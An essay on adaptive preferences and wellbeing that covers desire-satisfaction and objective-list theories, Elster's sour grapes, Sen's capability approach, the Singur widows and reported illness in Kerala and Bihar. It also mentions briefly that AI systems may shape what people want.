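# Adaptive preferences and whether getting what we want makes us well off

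## Wants, wellbeing and preferences shaped by circumstance

An adaptive preference is one that a person holds at least partly because the alternatives were, or seemed, out of reach. A woman who grew up where no girl went to secondary school may never have wanted to go, and she may truthfully say that she has what she wants from life. Much of welfare economics and moral philosophy treats getting what one wants as the measure of how well one's life goes. A person can score high on that measure either because she has a great deal or because she has learned to want little. Philosophers and economists have argued over such cases since the early 1980s.

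A person's wants can come to match the world because the world changes or because the wants do. In *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, Zinke gives the case of Ann, who has a banana and would prefer an apple. Someone could give her an apple or get her to prefer the banana. Ben is starving, and someone could feed him or get him to want to die. A count of satisfied wants comes out the same either way, but hardly anyone thinks the two ways of treating Ben are equally good. Changing the want is sometimes kinder, though. Zinke imagines a teenager who longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice that lessons can't fix, and thinks her parents would do well to interest her in painting or sport. So a blanket rule against changing wants would be wrong, and counting satisfied wants doesn't help us distinguish Ben's case from the teenager's.

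Zinke criticises preference utilitarianism, the moral view that the right act is the one that maximises satisfied preferences. The difficulty applies equally to someone who has no view about right action and only wants to know how well Ben's life is going.

Strictly speaking, a preference compares two things, as when Ann prefers the apple to the banana, while a want has a single object. The difference rarely matters, though a person who has never heard of an alternative can hardly have ranked it. A want is satisfied when the thing wanted comes about, whether or not the person knows it has. Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, points out that she need not feel any fulfilment either. Satisfaction in this sense depends on whether the world matches her wants, so she can have every want satisfied and still be in a bad mood.

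Actual wants are what a person wants now, with no correction for ignorance, habit or upbringing. Informed wants are what she would want after some specified correction, such as full information or careful reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes an orphan monk who began his training at the earliest age and has lived a sheltered life since. He can stay in the monastery or leave to work as a cook or a gardener, and he stays because he has no conception of either job. Remaining a monk is his actual want, though his informed want might be to garden.

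### Three theories of wellbeing

Philosophers use the word "wellbeing" to mean what is good for a person in itself, not merely as a means to something else. Wellbeing is also distinct from moral goodness. Giving money to charity may be a good thing to do whether or not it is good for the giver. Most philosophers sort theories of wellbeing into three kinds, which differ on whether a contented person who has little is well off.

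Hedonism is the view that only pleasant and unpleasant experience makes a life go well or badly for the person living it. It is appealing because it is hard to see how something could benefit me if I never enjoyed it. The standard objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that would give its user the experience of writing a great novel while she wrote nothing. Nozick thought that plugging in would be a mistake because people want to do things, not just experience doing them. According to hedonists, if a person who has little is content, her wellbeing depends only on how pleasant her experience is, not on what made it pleasant.

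Desire-satisfaction theory holds that a person's life goes well to the extent that her wants, actual or informed, are fulfilled. It can explain what the would-be novelist in the experience machine lacks, since she wanted to write a novel and hasn't written one. Economists adopted the theory because choices can be observed, whereas pleasure is hard to measure. It also fits the thought that something can't be good for a person if she doesn't care about it and never would. If actual wants are what count, a person who has little and wants no more is well off, but if informed wants count, the answer depends on what she would want if she knew more. Heathwood, who is sympathetic to the theory, grants that someone who has reduced his wants to suit his predicament seems unfortunate, and that a desire theorist may be unable to say so, because the man "is now getting everything he wants".

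Objective-list theory is the view that some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for a person whether or not she wants them. It implies that someone who has little is badly off in whatever listed goods she lacks, even if she is content. Critics call the theory elitist because its defenders tell people that things they neither want nor enjoy would be good for them. One reply is that an elitist theory can still be true. Another is that the theory implies nothing about interference, so someone can think a neighbour's life is impoverished and still hold that nobody has the right to interfere with it.

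On a hybrid view, the listed goods benefit a person only when she wants or enjoys them. Giving the contented person the goods she lacks would therefore not benefit her until she came to want or enjoy them, even though she is worse off than someone who has those goods and cares about them. Improving her life would require changing both her wants and her circumstances.

Two intuitions conflict here. One is that a person who has stopped wanting what she can't have is still worse off for lacking it, even if her desires don't reflect this. The other is that something can benefit a person only if she could care about it. Objective-list theorists rely on the first intuition and desire theorists on the second. Real cases help test how far each intuition can be applied before it becomes implausible.

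### What people achieve and what they could achieve

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed the capability approach, a different way of judging how people fare, partly in response to adaptive preferences (Teschl and Comim, 2005, *Adaptive Preferences and Capabilities*). According to the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns, Sen objected that no acceptable view of wellbeing should imply that a contented slave or an oppressed housewife is leading a good life. He proposed looking beyond what such people feel or want to what they do and are able to do.

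The capability approach distinguishes capabilities from functionings. A capability is a real opportunity to do or be something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* gives examples that include being well nourished, getting married and travelling. A functioning is a capability that the person has realised. Someone who is fasting and someone who is starving share a functioning because they eat equally little, but only the person fasting has the capability to eat more. Income is a poor guide to capabilities because people differ in what they can do with the same money. A disabled person may need costly equipment to get across town, while her neighbour can walk.

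Measuring capabilities does not solve the problem of adaptive preferences, for two reasons Robeyns gives in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*. First, somebody has to decide which capabilities matter, and if a community decides for itself, people brought up to expect little may leave out whatever they think is unattainable. Second, a person may have a real opportunity but believe that she doesn't, or that it is not for people like her. She then leaves it unused, and an observer trained to respect choices attributes this to her free decision. The British social scientist Tania Burchardt found something similar in the 1970 British Cohort Study. Among sixteen-year-olds who were able to stay in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced whether they chose to.

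Some writers in this tradition define "adaptive preference" partly by a standard of flourishing. The philosopher Serene Khader counts a preference as adaptive only if it conflicts with the person's basic flourishing, it arose in conditions that did not favour such flourishing, and we think she would not have formed it in better conditions. This definition is sensible for an aid worker who has to decide where to intervene. But it assumes too much about whether satisfying an adaptive preference makes someone better off, a question that a definition based only on the preference's origin leaves open.

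### Wants, ratings and perceptions

People who say that someone has "adapted" to bad circumstances may mean any of three things. The first is adapted wants, where the person stops wanting what she can't get. The social theorist Jon Elster's model case is the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The second is an adapted rating, where the satisfaction she reports drifts back up while her circumstances stay the same. Psychologists speak of hedonic adaptation when reported happiness or satisfaction returns towards its earlier level after a change in circumstances. The third is adapted perception, where she misjudges the circumstances themselves and believes, for example, that she is healthy when she is ill.

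Writers on the subject often don't distinguish these three changes. In her most general statement, Robeyns describes adaptation as a subjective assessment of wellbeing that doesn't match the person's objective situation, and all three changes could produce that. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* introduces adaptive preferences as people not desiring what they can never expect to achieve, but then illustrates them with very sick people who misjudge their own health. A sick woman who wrongly thinks she is well may want health as much as anybody.

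The mistake matters because each kind of adaptation is a problem for a different theory. The sick woman still wants to be healthy, and a want is satisfied only if the thing wanted is actually the case, so a desire theorist can easily say that her life is going badly in that respect. Her case is a problem for anyone who measures health by asking people how they are, and perhaps for hedonists, if her false belief keeps her cheerful. It would be a problem for desire theorists only if she had stopped wanting to be healthy.

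Ratings need still more care, because several steps separate an experience from a survey answer. Klausen, Emiliussen and colleagues (2022), in *The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation*, use the example of background noise. A person can sense the noise without noticing it, notice it without judging it, or judge it annoying and never say so. A reported score may therefore rise because the experience has become less unpleasant, or because the person now gives the same experience a higher number, which psychologists call "relabeling". For a hedonist, only the first change improves the person's life. Klausen and colleagues also list norms of modesty or gratitude among the possible explanations. A woman who thinks it shameful to complain may tell an interviewer that she is content while wanting many things she lacks.

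So we can't infer from a high rating that a person's wants have shrunk, or the reverse, since a person can give up hope of something and be miserable. Burchardt's evidence about sixteen-year-olds concerns what they wanted and doesn't show how satisfied they were. The three do affect one another. Klausen and colleagues, for example, expect that a person who keeps thinking that unemployment has made his life worse will tend to feel worse as a result. But such causal links need to be established case by case. The scale of the phenomenon is also uncertain. Robeyns accepts that adaptive preferences are real, but quotes the development researcher David Clark's view that the available evidence gives the adaptation argument "only limited support" and is hard to interpret.

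### Three wants and ten goods

A person can have everything she wants and still have little. Suppose there are ten equally important goods, among them enough food, schooling, safety at home and a say in local affairs, and a woman has three of them. Her satisfaction rate is the share of her wants that are met, and her attainment rate is the share of the ten goods she has. At first she wants all ten, so both rates are 30%. Over the years she stops wanting the seven she can't get. Her satisfaction rate rises to three out of three, or 100%, while her attainment rate stays at 30%.

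The last column of the table shows the number of met wants minus the number of unmet wants. A desire theorist might use this measure if they hold that unmet wants make a life worse and that all wants weigh the same.

| Invented case | Wants held | Wants met | Goods had, of ten | Satisfaction | Attainment | Met minus unmet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She wants all ten goods | 10 | 3 | 3 | 30% | 30% | −4 |
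| Her wants shrink to the three she has | 3 | 3 | 3 | 100% | 30% | 3 |
| She wants all ten and gets the other seven | 10 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 100% | 10 |
| Her wants shrink, then she comes to want seven other things that are already so | 10 | 10 | 3 | 100% | 30% | 10 |

The percentage is the same whether her wants shrank or the seven goods arrived. The subtraction distinguishes the two cases, giving 3 for shrinking the wants and 10 for supplying the goods, and a desire theorist could fairly cite this in its favor. But in the bottom row, she comes to want seven things that are the case anyway, such as the hill behind the village staying where it is, and her total is also 10 even though she has gained none of the missing goods.

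In an 1890 passage that Hart, Atkins and Tursi quote, William James defined self-esteem as success divided by pretensions. He observed that it grows "as well by diminishing the denominator as by increasing the numerator".

A desire theorist will ask who drew up the list of ten goods, and why it should apply to a woman who has no interest in seven of them. This is a fair question, and the attainment rate is only as sound as the answer. The example also leaves out her capabilities. She may have been able to get eight of the goods and turned down five, as a nun might, or she may never have been able to get more than three. Her wants, her goods and both percentages would be the same in either case. The satisfaction rate measures how many of her wants are met, not how she would rate her life in a survey, so she could have everything she wants and still call her life a four out of ten.

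Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, warns that AI systems that make many goods abundant could also become highly effective at satisfying wants they help to "induce, intensify, or narrow". Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that AI systems already help shape what people come to want. A society with such systems could reach a satisfaction rate of 100% either by giving people what they want or by changing their wants to fit what they have.

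## The fox and the grapes: wanting only what can be had

In La Fontaine's version of the fable, a starving fox sees ripe-looking grapes at the top of a trellis. He would gladly eat them but can't reach them, so he says that they are too green and fit only for louts. La Fontaine then asks whether this wasn't better than complaining. Jon Elster opened the chapter on sour grapes in his 1983 book with these verses. He had already built an argument on the fable in a 1982 essay, *Sour Grapes: Utilitarianism and the Genesis of Wants*.

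Elster criticized the idea that a society should choose between options by asking which of them best satisfies people's wants. Suppose a utilitarian has to decide whether the fox may have any grapes. The fox thinks they are sour only because he was already convinced that he would be excluded, a process Elster called adaptive preference formation. If the utilitarian concluded that excluding him does him no harm because he doesn't want the grapes, she would be justifying the exclusion with a preference that the exclusion produced.

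Elster thought the problem arose for every variety of utilitarianism and for other theories that rely on wants. In a footnote, he extended it to John Rawls's theory of justice, which compares people by their shares of "primary goods", such as income and opportunities, rather than by their satisfaction. He argued that when one person has more of one good but less of another, Rawls still needs preferences to decide whose bundle is better, and those preferences may have adapted.

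In his preface to the 2016 edition of *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Richard Holton finds two complaints against utilitarianism in Elster's argument. The first is that the theory may give no reason to choose one policy over another, because if wants adapted without limit, every policy would satisfy them. This is a point of logic, but it applies in full only if adaptation is unlimited. If wants adapted only partly, some policies would still satisfy them better than others. The second complaint is that satisfying an adapted want isn't good enough, because the fox would have done better with the grapes, however well he copes without them. This is an intuition about the fox's wellbeing, and a convinced desire theorist can reject it.

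Holton also points out that the fable is a slightly inaccurate illustration of adaptive preferences, because the fox wrongly believes the grapes are sour. He could have stopped wanting them, or even come to want not to eat them, without believing anything false. The economist Serge Kolm, whom Elster quotes alongside La Fontaine, remarked that the fox's attitude would be good Buddhism if he had not reached it through an illusion about the grapes. Kolm thought the illusion to expose was in desire itself.

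This difference matters to a desire theorist who counts informed wants. If the fox learned that the grapes were sweet, he would presumably want them again, so the theorist can say that he is worse off without them. But a fox who knows that the grapes are sweet and has simply stopped wanting them has no false belief to correct. Unless some other correction would revive the want, the theory implies that he loses nothing by going without. He is a harder case for the theory than the fable's fox, and he is closer to the people whom critics of desire theories worry about.

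### Sour grapes in the laboratory

Sjåstad, Baumeister and Ent (2020), in *Greener Grass or Sour Grapes?*, tested whether people respond to failure as the fox did. There is a rival piece of folk wisdom, that the grass is always greener on the other side, which suggests that failure should make a goal more attractive. The team turned both ideas into hypotheses and tested them in Norway and the United States, as they explain in Scientific American's *Does Failure Make Victory Seem Sweeter?*

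Sjåstad and colleagues ran six experiments with 1,304 participants in total. They randomly gave each participant good or poor feedback, on a practice trial of a cognitive test in five of the experiments and on academic performance in the other. Participants then predicted how they would feel about the goal ahead of them. People dealt with failure by dismissing the value of future goals, as the fox did. Because the feedback was random, the result can't be due to weaker performers having cared less from the start.

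An older pair of studies suggests that something similar happens with outcomes for which people are not responsible. Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, found that participants adjusted how desirable they judged a social or political event to be before it had happened. In "sweet lemons", the converse of sour grapes, a person comes to think better of something because she expects to be stuck with it.

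The people in these experiments resemble the fable's fox more than the quieter fox. Someone who predicts that success won't please her much has a belief about the goal, which may be false, and she may still want to succeed. A poor result on a practice trial is also a mild obstacle, since it lowers her hopes without putting the goal out of reach. All six of the 2020 experiments come from one team. The experiments are decent evidence that people disparage goals after a setback, but weak evidence about how years without schooling or enough food would change what a person wants.

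### Other ways in which wants and options come to match

Elster compared sour grapes with several processes that have similar causes or effects. In the opposite process, people want something because they can't have it. A man who prefers London while he lives in Paris, and Paris while he lives in London, has wants that depend on what he can have, as the fox does, but he wants what is out of reach. Elster called such preferences counteradaptive. If the man wants something only because he can't have it, it is unclear whether he loses anything by going without it. It is also unclear whether he gains anything by getting it if he then stops wanting it. Elster said a utilitarian who works only with preference rankings can't answer either question. He found these preferences less worrying for ethics than the fox's, because they create no conflict between a person's autonomy and his welfare.

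Learning is harder to separate from adaptation. Elster discusses a farm labourer who earns less than a factory worker but stays in the countryside, perhaps because he likes being his own master. On the standard view in economics, moving him to the city would lower his welfare. In a passage Elster quotes, Amartya Sen objected that "an initial reluctance to move does not imply a perpetual dislike". If the labourer moves and comes to prefer the city, he may have learned what city life is like, or he may have got used to it and resigned himself. Elster tells these apart by imagining that the labourer is sent back to the countryside.

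| Case | Ranking at the start | After moving | After moving back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labourer who learns | Country over city | City over country | City over country |
| Labourer who adapts | Country over city | City over country | Country over city |
| Man who starts in Paris | London over Paris | Paris over London | London over Paris |

Elster admits that the return journey is not a perfect test. Addiction can be irreversible even though the addict hasn't learned more about the alternatives, and changes that come from learning can sometimes be reversible.

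Still, the difference matters to utilitarians, because they can easily account for learning by giving more weight to the preferences of people who have tried both ways of life. A government could help by letting people try new ways of life without committing themselves. But Elster thought that people who grew up spending every second year in the countryside would have less character, even though their final choice would be better informed. The labourer who adapts in both directions poses a different problem. He prefers wherever he happens to be, so neither preference has a better claim to be his real one.

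Elster calls deliberately shaping one's own wants "character planning". Holton's examples are Stoics and Buddhists, who want their desires to fit the world and work at acquiring desires that do. The fox has no such aim. Elster describes him as subject to a drive, a blind causal mechanism that works "behind his back". A Stoic and a fox may both end up not wanting the grapes, so the difference lies in how they came to stop wanting them.

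In his 1983 preface, Elster says that his earlier work was too enthusiastic about character planning, the idea that people can choose their characters. Some states come about only as by-products of doing something else. Most insomniacs can't fall asleep by trying, and Stendhal couldn't become natural by trying. Giving up a want may be similar. A runner who can never race again because of a damaged knee will probably keep wanting to race if she checks every morning whether the want has gone. She may do better to take up coaching and let the want fade, but then it's unclear whether she planned the change or it just happened to her.

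Unlike the fox, whose wants changed to fit his options, people who precommit restrict their options to fit their wants. Elster's previous book took its title from Ulysses, who ordered his crew to tie him to the mast so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. A recovering alcoholic does the same kind of thing when he keeps no drink in the house. An outsider who sees only that a person has few options and wants nothing else could easily confuse precommitment with the fox's response.

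Other people can also manipulate someone's wants. The parents who steer a tone-deaf teenager from pop music towards painting do this out of kindness, and an employer might do it to keep wages low. Sour grapes doesn't require anyone to manipulate the fox or to profit from his despising the grapes. So if workers' contentment with low wages suits their employer, that alone doesn't show that the employer caused it.

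### Reversed rankings

Elster also proposed a formal test. A change in what a person can have shouldn't reverse her ranking of two options. Let P₁ and P₂ be her strict preferences when the feasible sets are S₁ and S₂. Her preferences are suspect if, for some options x and y, x P₁ y and y P₂ x, although only the feasible set has changed.

The fox in the fable fails the test because he would rather eat the grapes than go without when he thinks he can get them, but would rather go without when he thinks he can't. The labourer who adapts and the man who always prefers the other city also fail. The labourer who learns should pass, because his knowledge has changed as well as his options.

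But a fox who becomes indifferent between eating the grapes and going without them also passes the test, since his ranking hasn't reversed. He no longer wants the grapes, so an actual-desire theory implies that he loses nothing by going hungry. The test also compares rankings in two situations, so if a person has had the same few options all her life, an observer has to guess the second ranking. The runner preferred racing to coaching before her injury and may now prefer coaching. Whether she fails the test depends on whether only her options changed or she also thought the matter through, and we can't determine that from her rankings alone.

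Industrialisation, one of Elster's examples, can change what people have and what they want at the same time. The scores below, invented for illustration, show out of ten how well village life and town life would each satisfy the wants a weaver has in the village and the wants she later acquires in the town.

| Invented case | Village life, by village wants | Town life, by village wants | Village life, by town wants | Town life, by town wants |
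|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her wants rise | 6 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| Her ranking reverses | 6 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

In the first case her satisfaction falls from 6 to 4 when she moves from the village to the town. Better goods would have raised it by two points if her wants had stayed the same, but her rising wants lower it by four. A utilitarian who adds up satisfaction would conclude that industrialisation made her worse off. But she prefers town life to village life under both sets of wants, so a utilitarian who uses only rankings would conclude that it made her better off. Because her ranking never reverses, her wants pass Elster's test, even though she was fairly satisfied in the village only because she wanted little.

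In the second case she is equally satisfied before and after, and she always prefers the life she has. She opposes the factories before they arrive and is glad of them afterwards. Elster's test flags this case but doesn't identify which of her two rankings to trust. The test is therefore best at detecting wants that have reversed. It can't detect wants that have only shrunk or grown, and much of the argument over adaptation and wellbeing is about those.

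### What is wrong with the fox's preference?

Philosophers who think something has gone wrong with the fox disagree about what. A good account should also explain why the runner seems blameless, since she too has stopped wanting something she can't have.

Elster argues that the fox's preference is not autonomous because a drive produced it without the fox having any say. On this view, the runner's preference is autonomous if she deliberately worked on her wants, but apparently not if her desire to race simply faded over a year of coaching. Breakey (2010), in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, objects that Elster draws the line too sharply. People who tell themselves to grow up, or who burn their old photographs after a break-up, are consciously shaping their wants, though with far less effort than a Stoic. If some deliberate effort is enough for autonomy, many ordinary cases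 of giving up will count as autonomous.

Another difficulty is that everyone's wants have causes they didn't choose. Elster needs an account of autonomy that explains why a drive is a worse source of wants than an upbringing. If he defined autonomy as whatever remains once sour grapes and similar processes are excluded, his claim would be true by definition but explain nothing.

Even with a good definition, how someone came to want something may not determine how much that want matters. Breakey imagines Amy, whose parents forced her to practise tennis as a child because they hoped to make a fortune from her talent. She is now an adult, free of them, and loves the game. She would lose something valuable if she were forbidden to play, even though her love of tennis began with coercion. So an autonomy theorist may be right that the fox's preference has a bad history, but would still need to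 show that satisfying it does him no good.

Bovens (1992), in *Sour Grapes and Character Planning*, looks at the preferences a person ends up with instead of how they formed. He argues that character planning leaves a person with a coherent preference structure and that sour grapes does not. The fox's contempt for these grapes seems to fit this diagnosis, because it conflicts with his hunger and his continued liking for sweet fruit. The runner, by contrast, may have changed her other wants too. She no longer cares about her times or plans her year around races, and her new preference for coaching fits the life she now leads.

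Coherence is an attractive standard because it can be applied without knowing how a want arose. But it may miss adaptation that is thorough. A fox who had gone hungry since birth might have lost interest in all pleasant food, including fruit, and his indifference to the grapes would then fit perfectly with his other wants. Sen's cases of lifelong deprivation raise the same worry about people. On a coherence view, a person who has given up almost everything could have no defective preferences, even though someone who has given up only one thing could have one.

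The philosopher Ben Colburn locates the fault in covert influences, meaning those that would no longer explain a person's preference if she knew about them. The fox says he doesn't want the grapes because they are sour, while everyone else says it is because he can't reach them. He couldn't accept their explanation and still sincerely give his own. The runner can admit that she stopped wanting to race because her knee is ruined, and still not want to race. The influence isn't covert even if the want faded without her noticing, as long as the explanation would still hold once she learned it. Colburn's account gives the intuitive answer in both cases, and it treats the unreflective runner better than Elster's does.

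But Colburn's account doesn't clearly cover the quieter fox. That fox might be able to say that he gave up on the grapes because they were too high, in which case nothing about his preference is covert. Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, objects more generally that Colburn fails to show that anything is wrong with preferences formed through covert influences. This is a fair challenge when it comes to wellbeing, because the fox's ignorance of why he dislikes grapes doesn't by itself show that eating them would be good for him.

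Donald Bruckner thinks an adaptive preference is rational if the person who has it "would endorse it upon reflection", as Breakey quotes him. The runner passes this test easily, since she sees no point in longing for something her knee rules out. The fable's fox probably fails, because on reflection he would see that he has no evidence that the grapes are sour. The quieter fox may well pass, since he could recognize that the grapes are delicious but out of reach, and be glad not to want them. Amy would also pass, regardless of what her parents did.

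If reflection requires only a brief look, people will endorse many foolish preferences, but if it requires complete information about every alternative, hardly any preference will pass. The standards a person uses when she reflects may also come from the same upbringing as the preference. A woman who learned as a girl that ambition is unbecoming may examine her lack of ambition and approve of it.

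Bruckner's test explains why a preference can deserve respect even if it began badly, but it settles less about wellbeing than it may appear to. The runner can reasonably endorse not wanting to race and still be worse off than she would be with a sound knee, because a preference can be rational for someone in her position without that position being good for her. The philosopher Dale Dorsey denies that adaptation is ever the problem in such cases.

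### A Hellenistic defence of giving up

Breakey defends one kind of adaptation outright, which he calls "Hellenistic adaptation". In it, a person stops wanting something because the want was not making her happy. The name refers to the Hellenistic period of Greek philosophy, when the Stoics and Epicureans both held that happiness depends closely on having one's preferences fulfilled, which implies that it is unwise to want things one is unlikely to get. She may change her wants through years of discipline or hardly notice the change, so long as she was aware at some level that her efforts were failing and would probably keep failing.

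Breakey separates this from four other changes the runner could undergo. She might decide that it is wrong to want to race, and resist a desire she still has. She might conclude that nothing she does makes any difference, or that her happiness doesn't count, which Breakey calls resignation. She might come to believe that racing isn't worth anyone's time, which is the fox's error. Or she might disparage racing so often that her distaste hides a desire she still has. Breakey thinks this last habit explains much of what Elster describes, including why a rejected thing can seem worse than it is and why the scorn vanishes as soon as the thing becomes available.

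Breakey argues mainly that, other things being equal, a person who gives up an unrealistic want will be happier than one who clings to it. Someone who keeps the want suffers disappointment when she fails, and anxiety while the outcome is out of her hands. Epicurus thought some wants are also unpleasant simply to have, like an itch. An unrealistic want also takes up time and effort she could have spent on something else.

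A hedonist should find this persuasive, but it compares only two people who lack the same thing, one who wants it and one who doesn't. The runner who has stopped wanting to race may be happier than she would be if she still longed to, but that doesn't show she is as happy as she would be if she could race. La Fontaine's question is hard to answer for the same reason, since the fox did better than complain but would presumably have been better off still with the grapes.

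Believers in objective goods might worry that adaptation leads people away from what is really good for them. Breakey replies that real human goods have to suit human capacities. He borrows Martha Nussbaum's example of the childhood wish to fly, which she says people are better off for having given up. He also suggests that the limits of adaptation may help identify what people need. If people can't adapt to having no control over their lives, and become resigned instead, some control may be a need and not just a common want.

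He denies that Hellenistic adaptation must lead to unambitious lives. A Stoic can pursue a difficult goal with all her strength and take satisfaction in pursuing it well, so failing to reach it doesn't ruin her. This is sensible advice for the runner, who may have enjoyed training more than winning. It's less helpful when the missing thing is food, because the fox is still hungry however well it jumped.

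Finally, Breakey argues that adaptation can give a person more control over her life. The Stoic philosopher Epictetus warned that anyone who can grant or withhold what you want is your master. A woman who stops wanting her employer's approval has one less reason to obey him. That seems right, but she would also gain independence by finding another job, where she might still get the approval she wanted.

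All of this depends on the person being right about what she can have. Breakey accepts that adaptation may be misguided and gives an example from Epictetus. Girls from the age of fourteen see that men value them only for pleasure, so they put all their hopes in their looks. They have adapted to the opportunities they see without knowing about better ones, and Breakey thinks they would not endorse the result if they were properly informed. The runner's surgeon can tell her whether her knee will recover, but a girl who has never met an educated woman has no comparable way to find out what is possible for her. Whether something is possible for her may also depend on whether other people stop accepting that it is impossible.

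Even when the person is right about her options, Breakey limits what her preference can justify. It gives other people a reason to respect her consent or refusal in matters that concern her, but little reason to distribute resources or future opportunities on the assumption that others want the same things. A woman in an illiberal society may sensibly decide that she doesn't want a career, given the harm she would face for having one. If she concludes that no woman should have one, including her daughters, she has made the fox's mistake. A government would make the same mistake if it offered her daughters fewer jobs because she is content without one.

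## The widows of the Bengal famine and what people report about themselves

In 1944, a year after the Bengal famine, the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health surveyed people's health in Singur, near Calcutta. Lal and Seal (1949) published the results as *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944*. Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap (2017), in *Morbidity in India since 1944*, count the survey as India's first public health survey. In the 1980s Amartya Sen drew attention to its finding that far fewer widows than widowers called themselves ill or in indifferent health.

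Sen thought women with so little had come to accept poor health as normal, not that the widows were healthier. He may be right, but the comparison alone can't establish this, because it contains no independent measure of how ill the widows and widowers were.

The two groups probably also differed in age. Jensen reports in *Caste, Culture, and the Status and Well-Being of Widows in India* that about 55% of Indian women over sixty are widowed, against about 15% of men, partly because husbands are on average six years older than their wives. If the age gap was similar in 1944, women were widowed at younger ages than men, and the widowers in Singur may have been older and frailer than the widows. Widowers have also been freer than widows to remarry, and the healthy ones presumably did so most often, which would leave the sicker men to be counted as widowers.

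It also matters who answered the questions. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that in Indian health surveys one member of a household may answer for another. If a widow's brother-in-law answered for her, a low figure might mean only that he hadn't noticed she was ill. A widow who answered for herself may have known she was ill, but if she depended on her in-laws for food, complaining might have done her more harm than good. Ingrid Robeyns, in LibreTexts, relays Serene Khader's warning that observers can mistake such a trade-off for an adaptive preference, or attribute to psychology what is really a constraint on what a person can do.

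Even if Sen was right that the widows were sick and sincerely thought themselves well, they may still have wanted to be healthy. In that case, a desire theorist can agree that their lives were going badly. Singur is therefore a good reason to distrust what people report about their health, but it is a poor counterexample to the theory that getting what we want makes us well off, because a counterexample would need a claim about what the widows wanted.

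### Sen's argument against measuring satisfaction

Sen makes that claim elsewhere. In a passage from 1985 that Robeyns quotes, he wrote that feasibility affects "what we dare to desire and what we are pained not to get". In 1990 he added that people in longstanding deprivation "do not go on weeping all the time". They take pleasure in small mercies and limit their desires to what is realistic. So they may not seem badly off by measures of pleasure or fulfilled desire, even if they can't get enough food or decent clothes. Sen returned to the argument in *Development as Freedom* (1999).

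He concludes that comparing people by their satisfaction is unfair to those who have been deprived longest. Imagine two women with the same untreated illness and one free place at a clinic. The first fell ill last month and rates her life at three out of ten. The second has been ill for twenty years and has learned to live with it, so she rates hers at seven. A council that helps whoever is least satisfied will give the place to the first woman, and the second will lose out because she has adapted to her illness.

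A hedonist might reply that the newcomer is worse off if she suffers more, and that the council is right to treat her first. Sen's argument won't persuade someone who is sure of this, because it relies on the intuition that twenty years of illness are bad for a person even if she has stopped minding. But the hedonist has a separate reason to be wary of handing out places according to reported misery, since this favors people who complain and the ratings may be a poor guide to suffering. A hedonist could therefore agree with Sen about how to run the clinic but disagree with him about which woman's life is going worse.

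Sen proposes comparing people's capabilities instead. Whether the second woman can get treatment, eat properly or walk to the market doesn't depend on how resigned she is, so if only her attitude has changed by the twentieth year, her capabilities are the same as in the first.

Anyone who compares capabilities has to choose which ones count. Martha Nussbaum defends a list of central capabilities, but Sen has declined to give a fixed one. He thinks the choice should depend on the purpose of the comparison, since a study of famine and a study of disability in a rich country need different lists. He also thinks the public should settle the list and the weights by open discussion. This makes his approach more democratic but exposes it to Robeyns's worry about communities that expect little, since a village meeting in Singur might have left widows' health off the list. Sen can answer that discussion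 brings in people with other experience, and that a widow who hears about treatment elsewhere may revise her view of what is normal, but this answer works only if widows can attend and speak freely.

### Kerala and Bihar

Sen later found a much larger example of the pattern he saw in Singur when he compared Indian states in *Health* (2002), an editorial in the British Medical Journal. Kerala had the highest literacy in the country and a life expectancy of about 74 years, but it also had by far the highest rate of reported illness, both overall and at given ages. Bihar had poor schools, poor medical services and short lives, and its people reported among the least illness. Ranking the states' health by reported illness would almost exactly reverse their ranking by life expectancy. Americans reported even more illness than Keralans, disease by disease, so judged by these reports alone, Bihar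 would be the healthiest of the three and the United States the least.

Sen's explanation is that people with schooling and doctors recognise illness better, while people who grew up surrounded by disease may mistake a treatable symptom for a natural condition. In a 1992 lecture that Srinivasan and colleagues quote, he said that methodical use of medical services both reduces a person's illness and increases her perception of it.

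Sen made an exception for pain and other sensations. If you feel no pain, he wrote, no observer can sensibly insist that you have some. This exception helps hedonists, because Sen's comparison undermines a man's report about the state of his lungs but not his report about whether they hurt.

The gap between the states has lasted. According to *Morbidity transition at the national and sub-national level and their determinants*, Keralans reported 112 illnesses per thousand people in 1995 and 294 in 2018. The national rate rose from 56 to 79 over the same period, so Kerala's rate went from twice the national rate to nearly four times.

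Some of Kerala's extra illness may be real, though. People saved from an early death by medical care often live on with chronic conditions, which can raise the rate of illness even among people of the same age. *Age-specific analysis of reported morbidity in Kerala, India* (2007) found economic differences in reported illness within the state only among older workers and the elderly, mainly because of lifestyle-related chronic conditions. The way surveys define illness also matters. Srinivasan and colleagues explain that early national surveys counted people as ill if, for instance, they were confined to bed or couldn't carry on their normal activities, whereas later ones counted any departure from physical or mental wellbeing. Despite such changes, Kerala stayed well above the national average and Bihar well below it. Being confined to bed is harder to overlook than a mild symptom, which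 suggests that perception can't be the whole explanation, although a labourer who loses his wages if he rests may not go to bed at all.

Subramanian, Subramanyam and colleagues (2009), in *Are self-reports of health and morbidities in developing countries misleading?*, tested Sen's explanation on individuals. They reasoned that if deprivation makes people overlook their illnesses, less educated Indians should report no more illness than educated ones. In national surveys from 1995–96, 1998–99 and 2004, less educated people reported more. The odds of reporting any illness were 1.49 times as high for people with no formal education as for the most educated, and the odds of reporting sickness in the previous fifteen days were about 2.5 times as high. They concluded that researchers should be less dismissive of self-reports. Srinivasan and colleagues repeated the test on a 2014 survey and also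 found that people of lower social and economic status reported more illness.

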